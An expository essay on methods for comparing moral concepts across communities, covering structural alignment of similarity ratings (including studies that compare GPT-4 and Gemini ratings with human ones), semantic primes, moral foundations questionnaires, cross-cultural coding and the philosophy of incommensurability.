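The distances clearly support matching bad manners with *b*, because each is far from the other two words in its system, which are close together. They hardly help to decide whether *a* or *c* means cruelty, because that choice depends entirely on cruelty being slightly further from bad manners than betrayal is. If people in community A had put cruelty 0.7 from bad manners instead of 0.8, the top two matchings would have tied at 0.015. An error of that size is quite possible in similarity ratings, so the researcher should report the near tie as well as the best matching.

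Twenty words on each side can be matched one-to-one in about 2.4 billion billion ways, too many to list. Programs instead start from a guess and improve it step by step. They can get stuck on a matching that is better than similar ones but not the best overall, so researchers run them many times from different starting points.

### Leaving concepts unmatched

Requiring all of every concept's weight to be used forces a false match when one community has a concept that the other lacks. Suppose community B has a fourth word, *d*, for ritual pollution. If the weights on each side add up to one, each of A's words has a weight of 1/3 and each of B's has 1/4. A's three words can give 1/4 each to *a*, *b* and *c*, but each then has 1/12 left over, which must go to *d*. Ritual pollution would then count as a partial translation of cruelty, betrayal and bad manners.

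Partial matching doesn't require every word to be matched. For example, if each word has a weight of 1 and the researcher tells the program to match a total weight of 3, one of B's words can stay unmatched. Anything left unmatched belongs to the remainder.

The hard part is deciding how many concepts to leave unmatched. Leaving every concept unmatched would produce no mismatches, so the researcher has to set a quota of matches or add a penalty for each unmatched concept. But with a quota of three, exactly one of B's four words will lack a counterpart, even if community A has an equivalent for all four. It would be safer to try several quotas and see which concepts drop out first and whether the other matches stay the same.

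Partial matching also leaves fewer distances for choosing between candidate matchings. If community B had only *a* and *b*, the only distance to compare would be 0.75. This is equally close to A's distance of 0.8 between cruelty and bad manners and its distance of 0.7 between betrayal and bad manners. In both cases, either *a* or *b* could mean bad manners, so four matchings would tie.

### How well structural matching works

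Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola tested the method on embeddings that other researchers had trained on Wikipedia in several languages. Their program chose a translation for each English test word without a dictionary. The table compares its accuracy with that of a method trained on 5,000 translated word pairs.

| From English to | Structure alone | With 5,000 word pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 81.7% | 81.2% |
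| French | 81.3% | 81.2% |
| Italian | 78.9% | 76.3% |
| German | 71.9% | 73.6% |
| Russian | 45.1% | 51.7% |

For Spanish and French, using structure alone worked about as well as using the dictionary. On embeddings from less similar collections of text, accuracy fell to 49% for Italian, 38% for Spanish and 18% for Finnish. English and Spanish are equally related in both tests, so similar encyclopedia articles in the two languages probably explain much of the earlier success. Two communities' everyday moral talk may differ more than their encyclopedias do.

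Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2023) applied the method to colours in *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures*. They had similarity ratings from 426 people with typical colour vision for pairs drawn from 93 colours. They asked two language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, to rate the same pairs, giving each colour as a code. They then removed the labels and used the program to match the two sets of colours.

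The program matched 91.4% of the colours correctly with GPT-4's ratings and 11.8% with GPT-3.5's, while guessing would give about 1%. With LAB, a standard system that describes a colour with three numbers, it matched only 4.3%, even though LAB's distances correlated with people's ratings almost as well as GPT-4's ratings did (0.71 compared with 0.77). A high correlation therefore doesn't guarantee that individual items will be matched correctly. It may only show that reds are close to reds and blues to blues in both systems.

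Colour ratings from people with red-green colour blindness correlated at 0.57 with those from people with typical vision, but the program matched only 7.5% of the colours between the two groups. Here the mismatch reflects a real difference in what the groups perceive.

Emotions are closer to morality than colours are, and they proved harder to match. In *Correspondence of high-dimensional emotion structures elicited by video clips*, Asanuma, Koide-Majima and colleagues (2025) used ratings of the emotions people felt while watching 550 short videos. They compared structures partly because people may use a word such as "joy" differently. They first split the human ratings into two groups and compared them with each other, then compared the human ratings with those of Gemini, Google's language model.

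| Measure | Two human groups | Humans and Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between the distances | 0.86 | 0.56 |
| Same video matched | 16.4% | 2.4% |
| Same kind of video matched | 66.2% | 50.5% |

For the last row, Asanuma and colleagues sorted the videos into ten groups by the emotions they evoked. Matching a ghost with a skull would count as a success, because both are frightening. With shuffled ratings, about 1% of the videos were matched exactly and about 18% were matched to one in the same group.

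The human figures matter most for translation. If two halves of one set of people agree on only 16% of individual videos, a similar figure for two communities would not show that their concepts differ. Researchers who compare moral vocabularies should therefore split each community in half and match the halves to each other before comparing communities. Their results may also be more trustworthy for broad groups of concepts than for single words. For example, a method may reliably distinguish words for harming people from words for bad manners but be unable to distinguish cruelty from betrayal.

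None of these three studies matched moral vocabularies. A first test could use two communities with many bilingual speakers. Each community would rate how similar its own moral words are to one another, the program would use these ratings to match the two sets of words, and the bilingual speakers would judge the matches.

### Separating the senses of a word

Karidi, Grossman and Abend (2024), in *Locally Measuring Cross-lingual Lexical Alignment*, represented each word as a cloud of points. They collected up to 1,000 sentences containing the word and used a language model to produce a separate embedding for each use. A cloud can keep apart senses that a single embedding would mix. They then compared a word's neighbours with those of its translation across 16 languages, using distances between clouds instead of between single points.

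They avoided matching whole vocabularies at once, because the best overall match may match a small set of words badly to fit a larger one. Moral words are a small part of any vocabulary, so a program could translate thousands of words for animals and tools correctly and match the moral words badly, with little effect on its score.

Karidi and colleagues tested their measures against a database of words for relatives. Many languages have no single word for "cousin" and instead use separate words for older and younger cousins or for those on the mother's and father's sides. Languages with similar gaps in their vocabulary should align better. The measures based on words in context followed this pattern more closely than the measure with one embedding per word.

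Karidi and colleagues found that measures of how well words align across languages often disagreed about individual words, with correlations of only about 0.5. When they averaged the scores within areas of vocabulary, such as numbers or kinship, the correlations reached 0.93. These methods can therefore support a claim that kinship terms align better than verbs of motion, but they offer only weak support for a claim about "fair" and *juste*.

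Two words can have a low alignment score even when they can refer to the same thing. The English, German and Arabic words for "pig" can all refer to the same animal, but the English word aligned less well with the Arabic word than with the German one. Its neighbours in English and German included foods such as butter, but in Arabic they were all animals, perhaps because Islam forbids pork. "Brother" aligned poorly between English and Hebrew, possibly because the Hebrew word can also mean "hearth".

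### Does a matching structure fix a word's meaning?

The main objection to structural matching is that two sets of words can have the same internal distances but different meanings. Suppose community B's *a*, *b* and *c* are words of praise for loyalty, politeness and kindness. Kindness might be as close to loyalty as cruelty is to betrayal, and kindness and loyalty might be equally far from politeness. The matching that best preserves the distances would then translate "cruel" as "kind". If both vocabularies contained words of praise and blame, unequal numbers of each might reveal the mistake, but if the two sets mirrored each other, swapping them would preserve the distances equally well.

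People can recognize structural similarities of this kind without thinking the matched words are translations of each other. Liu and Lupyan show in *Cross-domain semantic alignment* that people can match doctors with pianos and nurses with violins.

*Using relations within conceptual systems to translate across conceptual systems* (Goldstone and Rogosky, 2002) describes the two theories behind this dispute. One is that a concept gets its meaning from its relations to other concepts, so "dog" depends on "cat", "domesticated" and "loyal". The other is that a concept gets its meaning from a connection to the world, such as seeing dogs. Stevan Harnad supports the second theory with a thought experiment in which someone tries to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese-Chinese dictionary, and only ever goes from one meaningless symbol to the next.

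The first theory also has the opposite problem. If a concept depends on all its relations, two people with slightly different beliefs would have no concepts in common. Goldstone and Rogosky's example is John, who thinks mushrooms grow from seeds, and Joan, who knows they grow from spores. It seems obvious that both are thinking about mushrooms. Jerry Fodor argued that calling their concepts similar rather than identical doesn't solve the problem, because measuring similarity would require some beliefs that both share exactly. Goldstone and Rogosky answer with a program that needs no shared beliefs. It matches John's concepts to Joan's using only how similar each person's own concepts are to one another. But finding the best match for a concept doesn't prove that the two have the same meaning.

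Law offers evidence about concepts much closer to moral ones. Vernie and Grabmair had nine language models turn ten provisions of EU law into decision trees, which lead from conditions to a verdict. They had another model match the conditions across the trees, then used a logic program to search for cases in which two trees gave different verdicts. Even trees with mostly matching structures gave different verdicts in many cases. For example, the models split evenly on whether the EU's AI Act bans a system that uses biometric data to sort people by race for the police. Legal commentators also disagree on this question.

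Structural matching can still narrow down the candidates, and a few known cases can then decide between them. In the example of cruelty and betrayal, comparing distances reduced six possible matchings to two plausible ones. The researcher could describe someone tormenting a dog for fun and ask people in community B which of their words applies. If they answer *a*, then *a* is the word for cruelty, *c* is the word for betrayal, and the matching that fit the distances second best was correct.

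A good anchor is a case for which the leading matchings predict different answers. Asking about someone who talks loudly at a funeral would probably only confirm that *b* is the word for bad manners, and both leading matchings already give it that meaning. Vernie and Grabmair's search for disagreements is one way to find better cases. If *a*, *b* and *c* could be words of praise, the researcher also needs to ask about their role, such as which word people would use to demand an apology.

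Goldstone and Rogosky report that their program worked much better when it combined internal relations with outside information than when it used either alone. *Connecting concepts to the world and each other* (Goldstone, Feng and Rogosky, 2005) develops the same approach. Goldstone and Rogosky's result is a good reason to collect both kinds of evidence, but it doesn't show how many anchors a moral vocabulary would need. One case can settle a choice between two words, but it can't establish where the concept of cruelty ends or whether people in community B would also use *a* for a harsh but deserved punishment.

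Anchors also work only if both communities interpret the case the same way. "Tormenting a dog for fun" already describes the act as torment and gives it a motive. If people in community B understand the scene as training a guard dog, their answer will reveal little about their word for cruelty.

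## Is there a neutral vocabulary through which moral concepts can be compared?

Direct mapping becomes laborious when there are many communities, because each pair needs its own mapping and sixty communities form 1,770 pairs. If researchers could translate every community's moral words into one shared vocabulary, sixty translations would be enough. Linguists have proposed a vocabulary of very simple words for this purpose, and psychologists and anthropologists have proposed lists of basic moral concerns. A neutral vocabulary would have to mean the same thing to everyone who used it and cover everything that each community's moral words cover.

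### Sixty-five simple meanings

Wierzbicka and her fellow linguist Cliff Goddard developed the Natural Semantic Metalanguage, a set of meanings, called semantic primes, that they think cannot be defined in simpler terms and can be expressed in every language. Wierzbicka proposed 14 primes in 1972. As linguists tested the idea on more languages, the list grew to 65 by 2014, and Wierzbicka (2021), in *"Semantic Primitives", fifty years later*, considers it complete. The list includes "someone", "do", "want", "know", "because", "good" and "bad", but not "fair", "harm" or "moral". Linguists who use the method explain such words by paraphrasing them in primes.

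Goddard (1998), in *Bad Arguments Against Semantic Primitives*, gives a paraphrase of "X lied to Y" that has four lines:

1. X said something to Y. Planting false evidence is therefore not a lie.
2. X knew that it was not true, which excludes honest mistakes.
3. X said it in order to make Y think it was true, which excludes jokes and novels.
4. "People think it is bad if someone does this." This line reports a general opinion, so a speaker can call something a lie without personally condemning it.

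A guest who praises a terrible dinner satisfies the first three lines of the paraphrase, but many people would not think badly of the guest, which may be why the praise seems a doubtful example of a lie. Goddard argues that the paraphrase fits experimental evidence that people consider some lies more typical than others.

A simplified paraphrase of "not fair", based on Wierzbicka's account of it as an appeal to a shared rule, could also have four parts:

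1. Someone did something to someone else. Nobody has to be dividing anything, so the line fits the boy whose magazine another child snatched.
2. People can't do things like this to other people. The boy's magazine shows that they physically can, so "can't" here means "may not", and most of the moral content depends on it.
3. All these people know this. A private dislike would not be enough.
4. Because of this, the other person can say that it is bad. This line gives the wronged person the right to protest.

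Griffith University's *Chart of NSM Semantic Primes* allows the phrase "someone can't do something". A translator would still have to check that the local word for "can't" also covers what people are forbidden to do.

This paraphrase fits *keth* and *ruvan* equally well, because it describes the normative role they share but omits which divisions break the rule. A linguist could add that a house with more people should have more grain, since "more" and "people" are primes. But the linguist would first have to study actual harvests to know that this line belongs in the definition of *ruvan* and not *keth*.

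### Can anyone show that a prime is missing?

A single language that lacks one prime would refute the claim of universality. Some proposed counterexamples relied on poor evidence. The philosophers Rom Harré and Michael Krausz argued from a verb ending that Wintu, an extinct language of northern California, has no full equivalent of "I". Goddard points out that Wintu also has a separate word for "I", *ni*. Another critic noted that Pitjantjatjara, an Australian language, uses the same verb for thinking, listening and heeding. Goddard replies that each sense requires a different sentence pattern, so the verb has three meanings, much as "see" in English can also mean "understand".

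The prime "part" is harder to defend. The linguists David Nash and David Wilkins argue that Warlpiri, another Australian language, has no word for it. Wierzbicka answers with a Warlpiri translation of the Bible, in which a body "has" a head, two arms, two legs and many others, and she takes "many others" to mean "many other parts". She cares about the dispute because she wants people everywhere to be able to discuss global ethics, including the sale of human organs, in words that translate.

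She may well be right that Warlpiri speakers could condemn that trade. But if a sentence can express "part" without a special word for it, it is unclear what evidence would show that a language lacks the prime. Goddard generally replies to doubts about testing that primes are the meanings of ordinary words, and that critics have always had a definite list to check. The list has also changed in response to research, as when "mine" replaced "have". Wierzbicka acknowledges that one linguist's doubts about "feel" in Igala, a Nigerian language, have not yet been fully answered in print.

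Goddard also says that people don't normally think in primes or break sentences down into them, so experiments on how quickly people understand words cannot refute the theory. Researchers could instead test paraphrases of moral words, for example by giving the paraphrase of "not fair" to people who speak no English and seeing whether they sort new cases as English speakers do.

### Moral foundations and kinds of cooperation

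Moral foundations theory, developed by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and others, compares communities by how much they value certain foundations, originally five: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Researchers measure each one with a questionnaire, so they can describe a community's morality as a short list of scores.

In *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) object that this list has no underlying principle and leaves out duties to family, bravery and property. They derive their own list from game theory, the mathematical study of situations in which each person's best choice depends on what others do. Their theory, morality as cooperation, holds that moral rules solve recurring problems of cooperation. For instance, dividing a disputed resource is a bargaining problem, and fairness is a solution to it. The theory predicts that people everywhere will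 approve of seven kinds of cooperative behaviour.

To test this, Curry and colleagues collected 3,460 paragraphs about 60 societies from an archive of ethnographies, which are detailed descriptions of how particular peoples live. The paragraphs came from 603 works published between 1704 and 2009. Two of the researchers decided whether each paragraph presented any of the seven behaviours as morally good or bad. A third coder, who did not know the hypothesis, then went through the 1,426 paragraphs that the first two had considered relevant. The table shows how well the coders agreed before they discussed their differences, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

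| Behaviour | Societies where coders found approval | Agreement between coders |
|---|---|---|
| Respecting others' property | 54 | 0.75 |
| Helping family | 47 | 0.52 |
| Helping one's group | 44 | 0.47 |
| Returning favours and injuries | 43 | 0.66 |
| Respecting superiors | 35 | 0.56 |
| Being brave | 32 | 0.65 |
| Dividing disputed resources | 9 | 0.14 |

Of the final 962 judgments Curry and colleagues recorded, 961 were positive. The exception came from the Chuuk of Micronesia, who could admire open theft as a sign of dominance. The researchers suggest that respect for property had given way to another form of cooperation, displaying strength to settle a conflict without a fight. Seven other paragraphs described the Chuuk as valuing property.

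### Does coding in English assume the answer?

Coders were instructed to count any mention of "family loyalty" or "property rights" as approval. But "loyalty" normally implies praise, just as "theft" implies condemnation, and the coders see only the English word the ethnographer chose. If a hunter takes meat from a neighbour's rack without asking, an ethnographer who calls this "stealing" has already decided that it violates property, while one who calls it "sharing" has decided that it does not.

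Whether coders find fairness in a text depends heavily on how the codebook defines it. The third coder counted general sharing as fairness, but the other two counted only divisions that settled or prevented a dispute. Both sides found fairness in 22 paragraphs, and only one side did in another 185. They settled on the narrow meaning, which is one reason they found fairness in only nine societies. The Kapauku of New Guinea have an idea of justice that they call *uta-uta*, or "half-half", and their ethnographer wrote that it comes very close to "equity". The ethnographer had therefore already translated the concept long before the coders began.

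The study is still good evidence that people in very different societies approve of some of the same kinds of conduct. The coders sometimes disagreed about whether a paragraph expressed approval, but one never saw approval where another saw disapproval. A society that condemned helping relatives would have counted against the theory, and the coders found none. The study doesn't show that these societies group the conduct into the same seven categories or have a word for each.

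The list may also leave out too much. In a comment published with the article, the psychologist Paul Bloom points out that people everywhere care about how others treat the dead, and that they condemn some sexual acts that have nothing to do with cooperation. Curry and colleagues reply that sexual morality may be about cooperation, because infidelity breaks an agreement and monogamy shares out partners equally. They also suggest that some Hindus refuse to kill cows because they see the animals as family. But the more broadly cooperation is defined to cover such cases, the less the theory predicts. The theory that all immorality is a form of harm has the same problem.

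The philosopher David Wong cites Confucian ritual, which people value partly for its grace and beauty. Curry and colleagues answer that people have many values and that only the cooperative ones are moral. Someone who considers graceful ritual part of good character would reject that division, so a vocabulary based on it is not neutral between the two views.

### When do two scores mean the same thing?

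A questionnaire avoids relying on the ethnographer's choice of words, but people in different communities may understand its statements differently. If they do, the questionnaire lacks measurement invariance, the property of measuring the same thing in the same way in different groups.

Suppose a questionnaire measures loyalty with two statements, "I stand by my friends" and "I would defend my country". Statisticians assume that a person's answer to each is roughly

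answer = baseline + slope × loyalty.

In community A, both statements have a baseline of 1 and a slope of 1, so someone whose loyalty is 2 answers 3 to each. Community B lives under a foreign government, and people there are wary of the statement about their country, so that statement's baseline is 0. Someone there with the same loyalty answers 3 and 2, which averages 2.5, so community B looks less loyal even though its people are equally loyal.

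Researchers test for invariance at three main levels, each stricter than the last:

- **Configural:** the same statements belong together in both communities. This would fail if the statement about defending one's country went with obedience in community B instead of loyalty.
- **Metric:** the slopes are also equal, so a given difference in loyalty changes the answers by the same amount. Researchers can then compare how loyalty relates to other things, such as age.
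- **Scalar:** the baselines are equal too. Only then can researchers compare the communities' average scores. Communities A and B fail at this level.

The tests can't detect every problem. If the baseline in community B were 0 for both statements, all the answers there would be 1 point lower than in community A, exactly as if loyalty in community B were lower by 1. A translation that made every statement sound more demanding could have this effect.

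### How fairness became two foundations

In *Morality Beyond the WEIRD*, Atari, Haidt and colleagues rebuilt the Moral Foundations Questionnaire because researchers had designed the old one mainly for Western participants. They first tried about a hundred statements on 840 people in the United States and India, then refined them with participants in those two countries and in Iran, Ecuador and China. They chose the final 36 using answers from 3,902 people in 19 countries, including Kenya, Japan, Peru and Saudi Arabia.

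The new questionnaire replaces the single fairness score with separate scores for equality and proportionality. One equality statement is that the world would be better if everyone made the same amount of money, and one proportionality statement is that people who work harder should end up with more. In a later sample from the United States, India and Canada, the two scores had a correlation of only 0.02, so knowing someone's score on one barely helps predict their score on the other, which could not be seen from a single fairness score.

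Equality is close to *keth*, but *ruvan*, which follows need, fits neither scale. The first set of statements included one about giving people resources according to their needs. Among Americans, agreement with it correlated at 0.43 with the old fairness score, more strongly than agreement with any of the statements about rewarding hard work. But Atari and colleagues did not analyse this statement, or the others about need, in the following rounds. So a river villager who filled in the final questionnaire could not express the principle by which the village divides its grain.

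Atari and colleagues tested the configural level by checking separately in each of the 19 countries whether the statements formed the expected six groups. On one common index, where 1 is a perfect fit and 0.90 is usually acceptable, the results ranged from 0.79 in Argentina to 0.91 in the United Arab Emirates. After they allowed for 21 pairs of closely related statements, the average was 0.89. Other indices were more favourable, and they considered the fit acceptable in most countries. They also compared women with men, and Christians, Muslims and people with no religion with one another. The results were mixed, and they concluded that there was some support for metric invariance but advised caution about differences between religious groups.

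According to *Decoding morality across cultures* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2024), purity varied most with culture, and people in less Western societies endorsed it more. Comparing these averages requires scalar invariance, and results from the first round of the study are a reason for caution. Indians agreed more than Americans that the human body is like a temple (3.76 compared with 2.96), but also that nothing about the body is sacred (2.75 compared with 1.81). Indian participants may have been readier to agree with statements in general, or the two groups may have understood "sacred" differently.

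The relations between moral concerns also varied. One statement in the first round was that it is unfair to give some people more just so that everyone ends up equal. Americans with high scores on the old fairness scale tended to reject it (a correlation of −0.27), whereas Indians with high scores were slightly more likely to accept it (0.12). Readiness to agree could explain part of this difference too. If the difference is real, high scores on the old fairness scale went with support for redistribution in the United States but not in India, and a mapping that treated the two countries' scores as equivalent would be misleading.

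### Asking people what makes someone good

Purzycki, Pisor and colleagues argue in *The Cognitive and Cultural Foundations of Moral Behavior* that ready-made scales often suit neither the people nor the place being studied. People who can't read or who rarely use numbers find the scales confusing, and many languages have no word for "moral". The researchers instead used free listing, the method behind the Mongolian and Chinese lists of immoral acts. They asked more than 600 people at eight sites to name up to five behaviours that make someone good and up to five that make someone bad.

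They scored each answer by how early it came. If someone lists *n* behaviours and mentions honesty in position *k*, honesty scores (n + 1 − k) / n. Second place on a list of four scores 0.75. Anyone who doesn't mention honesty counts as 0, and its salience is the average over everyone. Across all the sites, the most salient specific answers were generosity (0.18) and helpfulness (0.17) for good people, and theft (0.26) and dishonesty (0.16) for bad ones. The table gives the top answer at each site, leaving out vague ones such as "has a good heart".

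| Site | A good person | A bad person |
|---|---|---|
| Coastal Tanna, Vanuatu | is generous | steals |
| Inland Tanna, Vanuatu | is hospitable | steals |
| Hadza, Tanzania | is loving | murders |
| Lovu, Fiji | is honest | steals |
| Yasawa, Fiji | goes to church | steals |
| Mauritius | speaks well | is violent |
| Marajó, Brazil | is helpful | is ignorant or arrogant |
| Tyva Republic, Russia | is honest | is dishonest |

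Purzycki and colleagues then tried to place these answers in the two theories' categories. Theft went under fairness in moral foundations theory but under property in morality as cooperation. Honesty had no clear place among the seven kinds of cooperation, and the researchers put question marks beside churchgoing, polite speech and the use of drugs and alcohol. A ready-made questionnaire or a fixed codebook would not have revealed that these answers were hard to classify.

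People who had listed honesty or dishonesty were slightly more likely to follow the rules in a game where they could cheat unobserved, although religious beliefs predicted rule-following better.

The researchers still wrote the original question in English and translated all the answers into English before sorting them. The question, what makes someone a "good/virtuous/moral person", treats three English words as interchangeable. In the answers from Marajó, "ignorant or arrogant" translates *ignorante*, which there means someone who ignores other people's opinions and considers their own superior. A reader who saw only the English label "ignorant" would probably think of a lack of education.

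### Which local notion does "moral" match?

In 2016, the anthropologist Clark Barrett and colleagues published an experiment on whether people judge accidental wrongs less harshly than intentional ones. They described thefts, poisonings, injuries and the eating of forbidden food to people in eight small-scale societies and two Western ones, and found that intentions affected these judgments much more in some societies than in others. In *How not to combine ethnography and experiments* (Cognition and Culture), the anthropologist Dan Sperber objected that their article uses "moral" more than a hundred times without asking which local notion, if any, corresponds to it. He also doubted that "bad person", "on purpose" and "punish" are similar enough across cultures for researchers to compare the answers as numbers.

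Sperber's main example was Yasawa, where people gave nearly the same mild rating to every act, intentional or not. They may have thought intentions were irrelevant, or considered it proper to point to the middle of the scale each time. The theft in the story also took place among strangers, while almost everyone on Yasawa knows everyone else. Other research had found that villagers there consider stealing from expensive tourist resorts more acceptable than stealing from one another.

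Barrett replied in the comments that, as far as he knows, every language has a word for "bad", but not every language has one for "morality". Because "bad" can also describe spoiled tuna, which nobody thinks should be punished, the experiment had also asked whether others would think poorly of the person and whether the person deserved punishment. The answers to the three questions largely rose and fell together. These questions identify a moral judgment by its normative role, without relying on a local word for "moral". This is a reasonable answer to the charge that the experiment may not have measured moral judgments at all. It doesn't explain the Yasawan ratings, and Barrett accepted that some or even all of the variation could come from how people interpreted the stories.

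Sperber proposed that anthropologists at each site answer the same few questions, such as whether people there judge some harmful acts the same way whether or not they were accidental. Each anthropologist would combine long observation with experiments designed for that community. Semantic primes could help word the shared questions. In *On folk conceptions of mind*, Wierzbicka (2006) rephrases a scholarly question about "agency" by saying that people do some things because they want to and other things not because they want to, and asking how people in different places think about this. A question in these terms is easier to translate than one about agency or intent, and people can answer it in their own moral vocabulary.

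### What a shared vocabulary hides

Translating through a third vocabulary saves less work than the figure of sixty translations suggests. Suppose the shared vocabulary contains "fairness", and researchers correctly record that *keth* and *ruvan* are both narrower than it. The two words could still be equivalent, overlap or have no cases in common. If the researchers instead record both words as equivalent to "fairness", they will falsely conclude that *keth* means *ruvan*. To find out how the words relate, researchers still have to ask both villages about the same harvests.

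A shared vocabulary is more useful for broad comparisons, such as whether 60 societies approve of helping relatives, and for wording the questions researchers ask each community. In finer comparisons, its categories reflect the judgments of the people who chose them. Psychologists dropped some statements about need, and coders did not count general sharing as fairness, although generosity was the most salient specific answer when people at eight sites described a good person.

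Researchers could test how much such choices matter by building a second vocabulary from another language. For example, they could take the main distinctions that Chinese speakers make with *bu daode*, code the same 60 societies with them, and check whether the same societies still look alike. Where the two vocabularies group the societies differently, they would need to go back to the local words and the acts those words describe.

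## Does incommensurability make translation impossible?

Going back to the local words helps only if an outsider can learn what they mean and explain it to others. Some philosophers doubt that this is always possible, because they think two communities' concepts can be incommensurable. The word comes from geometry, where the side and the diagonal of a square have no common measure because no unit, however small, fits into both a whole number of times. In 1962 the historian of science Thomas Kuhn and the philosopher Paul Feyerabend applied the term to successive scientific theories. As Kuhn recalls in *Commensurability, Comparability, Communicability* (1983), both claimed that words such as "force" and "element" often change their meaning from one theory to the next, and that nobody can then define all the terms of one theory in the vocabulary of the other. Conceptual incommensurability is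 the more general claim that two systems of concepts cannot be fully translated into each other.

Moral philosophers also call goods incommensurable when people cannot rank them or measure them on one scale. Joseph Raz calls two options incommensurable if neither is better than the other and they are not equally good. Someone may find a career in law neither better nor worse than one in music. A slightly higher salary in law may not make it the better choice, as it would if the two were exactly equal. Ruth Chang uses the word more narrowly, for goods that have no common unit of value, and points out that people can often compare such goods anyway. She argues that some options are "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal.

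Neither kind of incommensurability implies the other, and only the conceptual kind threatens translation. A person torn between law and music may understand both careers perfectly. Conversely, French has no single word for everything English speakers call a mat, yet a shop can price every *tapis*, *paillasson* and *carpette* in euros. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Incommensurability of Scientific Theories* makes a similar distinction within science. Scientists may classify things in ways that don't translate, or they may share a classification but weigh accuracy and simplicity differently when choosing a theory.

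### Categories that cut across each other

Kuhn later narrowed his claim to what he called kind terms, such as "dog", "ring" and "planet". In English these are roughly the nouns that can follow "a" or "an". Kuhn (1990) argues in *The Road Since Structure* that two kinds cannot share members unless one is a subtype of the other. All dogs are animals, for example, but no dog can also be a cat. If people came across a creature that seemed to be both a dog and a cat, they would have to redraw part of their classification, not just add a word for it.

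Kuhn uses the planets as an example of incommensurability. Ptolemy's followers counted seven, all travelling around the Earth: the Moon, Mercury, Venus, the Sun, Mars, Jupiter and Saturn. Copernicus counted six, all travelling around the Sun: Mercury, Venus, the Earth, Mars, Jupiter and Saturn. Neither category contains the other, so a follower of Ptolemy could not express what Copernicans meant by "planets travel around the sun".

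Adding the missing word is difficult because people learn such words in groups. In *Dubbing and Redubbing*, Kuhn describes how students learn Newton's mechanics. They hear that force equals mass times acceleration before they know exactly what "mass" means, and the law then gives them a way to measure mass. They learn mostly from examples, such as stretched springs and falling bodies, and hardly at all from definitions. In this way they learn what the words mean while learning how the world works. A translator who wanted to add "mass" in Newton's sense to an older vocabulary would also have to add "force" and the law.

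Kuhn thought that, with enough effort and imagination, a speaker of one language can understand anything said in another. But the learner becomes bilingual, which is different from being able to translate. A bilingual also has to remember which community is listening, because the same sentence may mean something else to the other one. And the two vocabularies must overlap a good deal, or a newcomer couldn't begin to learn the second.

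Mapping by degrees works well for categories that partly overlap. The Ptolemaic and Copernican lists of planets share five bodies, so the Copernican concept covers 5/7 (0.71) of the Ptolemaic one, and the Ptolemaic concept covers 5/6 (0.83) of the Copernican one. The Sun and the Moon are only on the Ptolemaic list, and the Earth is only on the Copernican one. Kuhn would not call this a translation, because for him a translation must replace each sentence with one in the other language without changing whether it is true. But a reader who knows which bodies differ can tell which sentences would come out wrong.

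The numbers alone don't explain why the lists differ. Copernicans swapped two bodies for one because they had changed their minds about what travels around what.

Kuhn's rule against overlap may also apply only partly to moral words. One remark can be a lie, an insult and a betrayal, and people who learn a new word for a wrong seldom have to give up an old one. The rule fits better where a community's words exclude each other, as "gift" and "bribe" do in many contexts. If another community had one word for both wedding presents and money given to a judge before a trial, English speakers could not adopt it as a third category alongside "gift" and "bribe" without rethinking the line between them. They could still list it in a separate column of a table, and Kuhn says that words added from another vocabulary must be kept apart from the rest.

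### Davidson's argument against untranslatable schemes

Donald Davidson thought that talk of radically different systems of concepts made no sense. In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974), he notes that defenders of the idea always seem to explain the foreign system in their own language. The linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf, for example, claimed that Hopi and English could not be "calibrated", yet he used English to convey what Hopi sentences mean.

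Davidson first considers complete failure, in which no significant part of one language translates into another. His argument has roughly six steps:

1. People have different conceptual schemes only if their languages don't translate into each other. A completely different scheme would therefore be a completely untranslatable language.
2. To recognise such a thing as a language, we would need some test other than translation. The usual suggestions are that a language organises the world or our experience, or that it fits the evidence.
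3. Only a collection of things can be organised. Someone can arrange the shoes and shirts in a closet, but an order to organise the closet itself, and not its contents, would be baffling. If a language sorts things that we can also pick out, such as lost buttons and stubbed toes, it must be a good deal like ours.
4. A theory that fits all possible evidence, past, present and future, is simply true. A completely different scheme would thus be one that is largely true but untranslatable.
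5. We don't understand truth in a language independently of translation. Davidson relies here on a test devised by the logician Alfred Tarski. A theory of truth for German, written in English, must yield statements such as "'Schnee ist weiss' is true if and only if snow is white", whose second half translates the German sentence.
6. We therefore cannot make sense of a language that is largely true but untranslatable.

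Partial failure of translation requires a separate argument. Davidson imagines an interpreter who knows only which sentences people accept as true. Whether they accept a sentence depends on both what it means and what they believe. A friend who sees a ketch and calls it a yawl, a similar kind of boat, may have misidentified the boat or may use the word differently. The second explanation is more likely if the friend has good eyesight and a clear view.

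An interpreter of an unknown language must begin by assuming that its speakers are right about most things, by the interpreter's own standards. Philosophers call this the principle of charity. Davidson insists that the assumption is necessary because there are no mistakes to find until the interpreter has matched the speakers' sentences with their own. Differences therefore show up only against a background of wide agreement. It also follows, he argues, that no evidence can force an interpreter to attribute a remaining difference to people's concepts rather than their beliefs. He concludes that nobody could be in a position to judge that others have radically different concepts. He doesn't think that everyone shares one conceptual scheme either, since calling schemes the same makes no sense if they can't meaningfully be called different.

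Davidson accepts that a language may have a simple word whose extension no word in another language matches, provided that enough else translates to make the gap clear. The moral words *keth* and *ruvan* fit this description, because both villages can talk about sacks, households and harvests. Mapping by degrees records such gaps and does not depend on translation failing completely.

The point about concepts and beliefs is harder to answer. A membership profile records how many people accept sentences such as "this act is *brenn*", the evidence Davidson's interpreter starts with, so we cannot tell from the profile alone whether two communities differ in their concepts or in their beliefs. Giving both communities the same facts removes one difference in belief, but there could always be others. Still, evidence may favour a conclusion without proving it, as good eyesight does in the case of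 the boat. A mapping includes confidence scores, so it can indicate which explanation is more likely.

Charity can also match words that express different attitudes, as happened with the invented figures for *tolva*. Choosing the word with the highest overlap applies charity to a single word, because it makes the two communities agree about as many cases as possible. This method picked *osk*, which expresses pity, not blame. Davidson mentions that a fuller theory would consider attitudes other than accepting a sentence as true, such as wishing it were true. For moral words, it would also have to include blaming and apologising.

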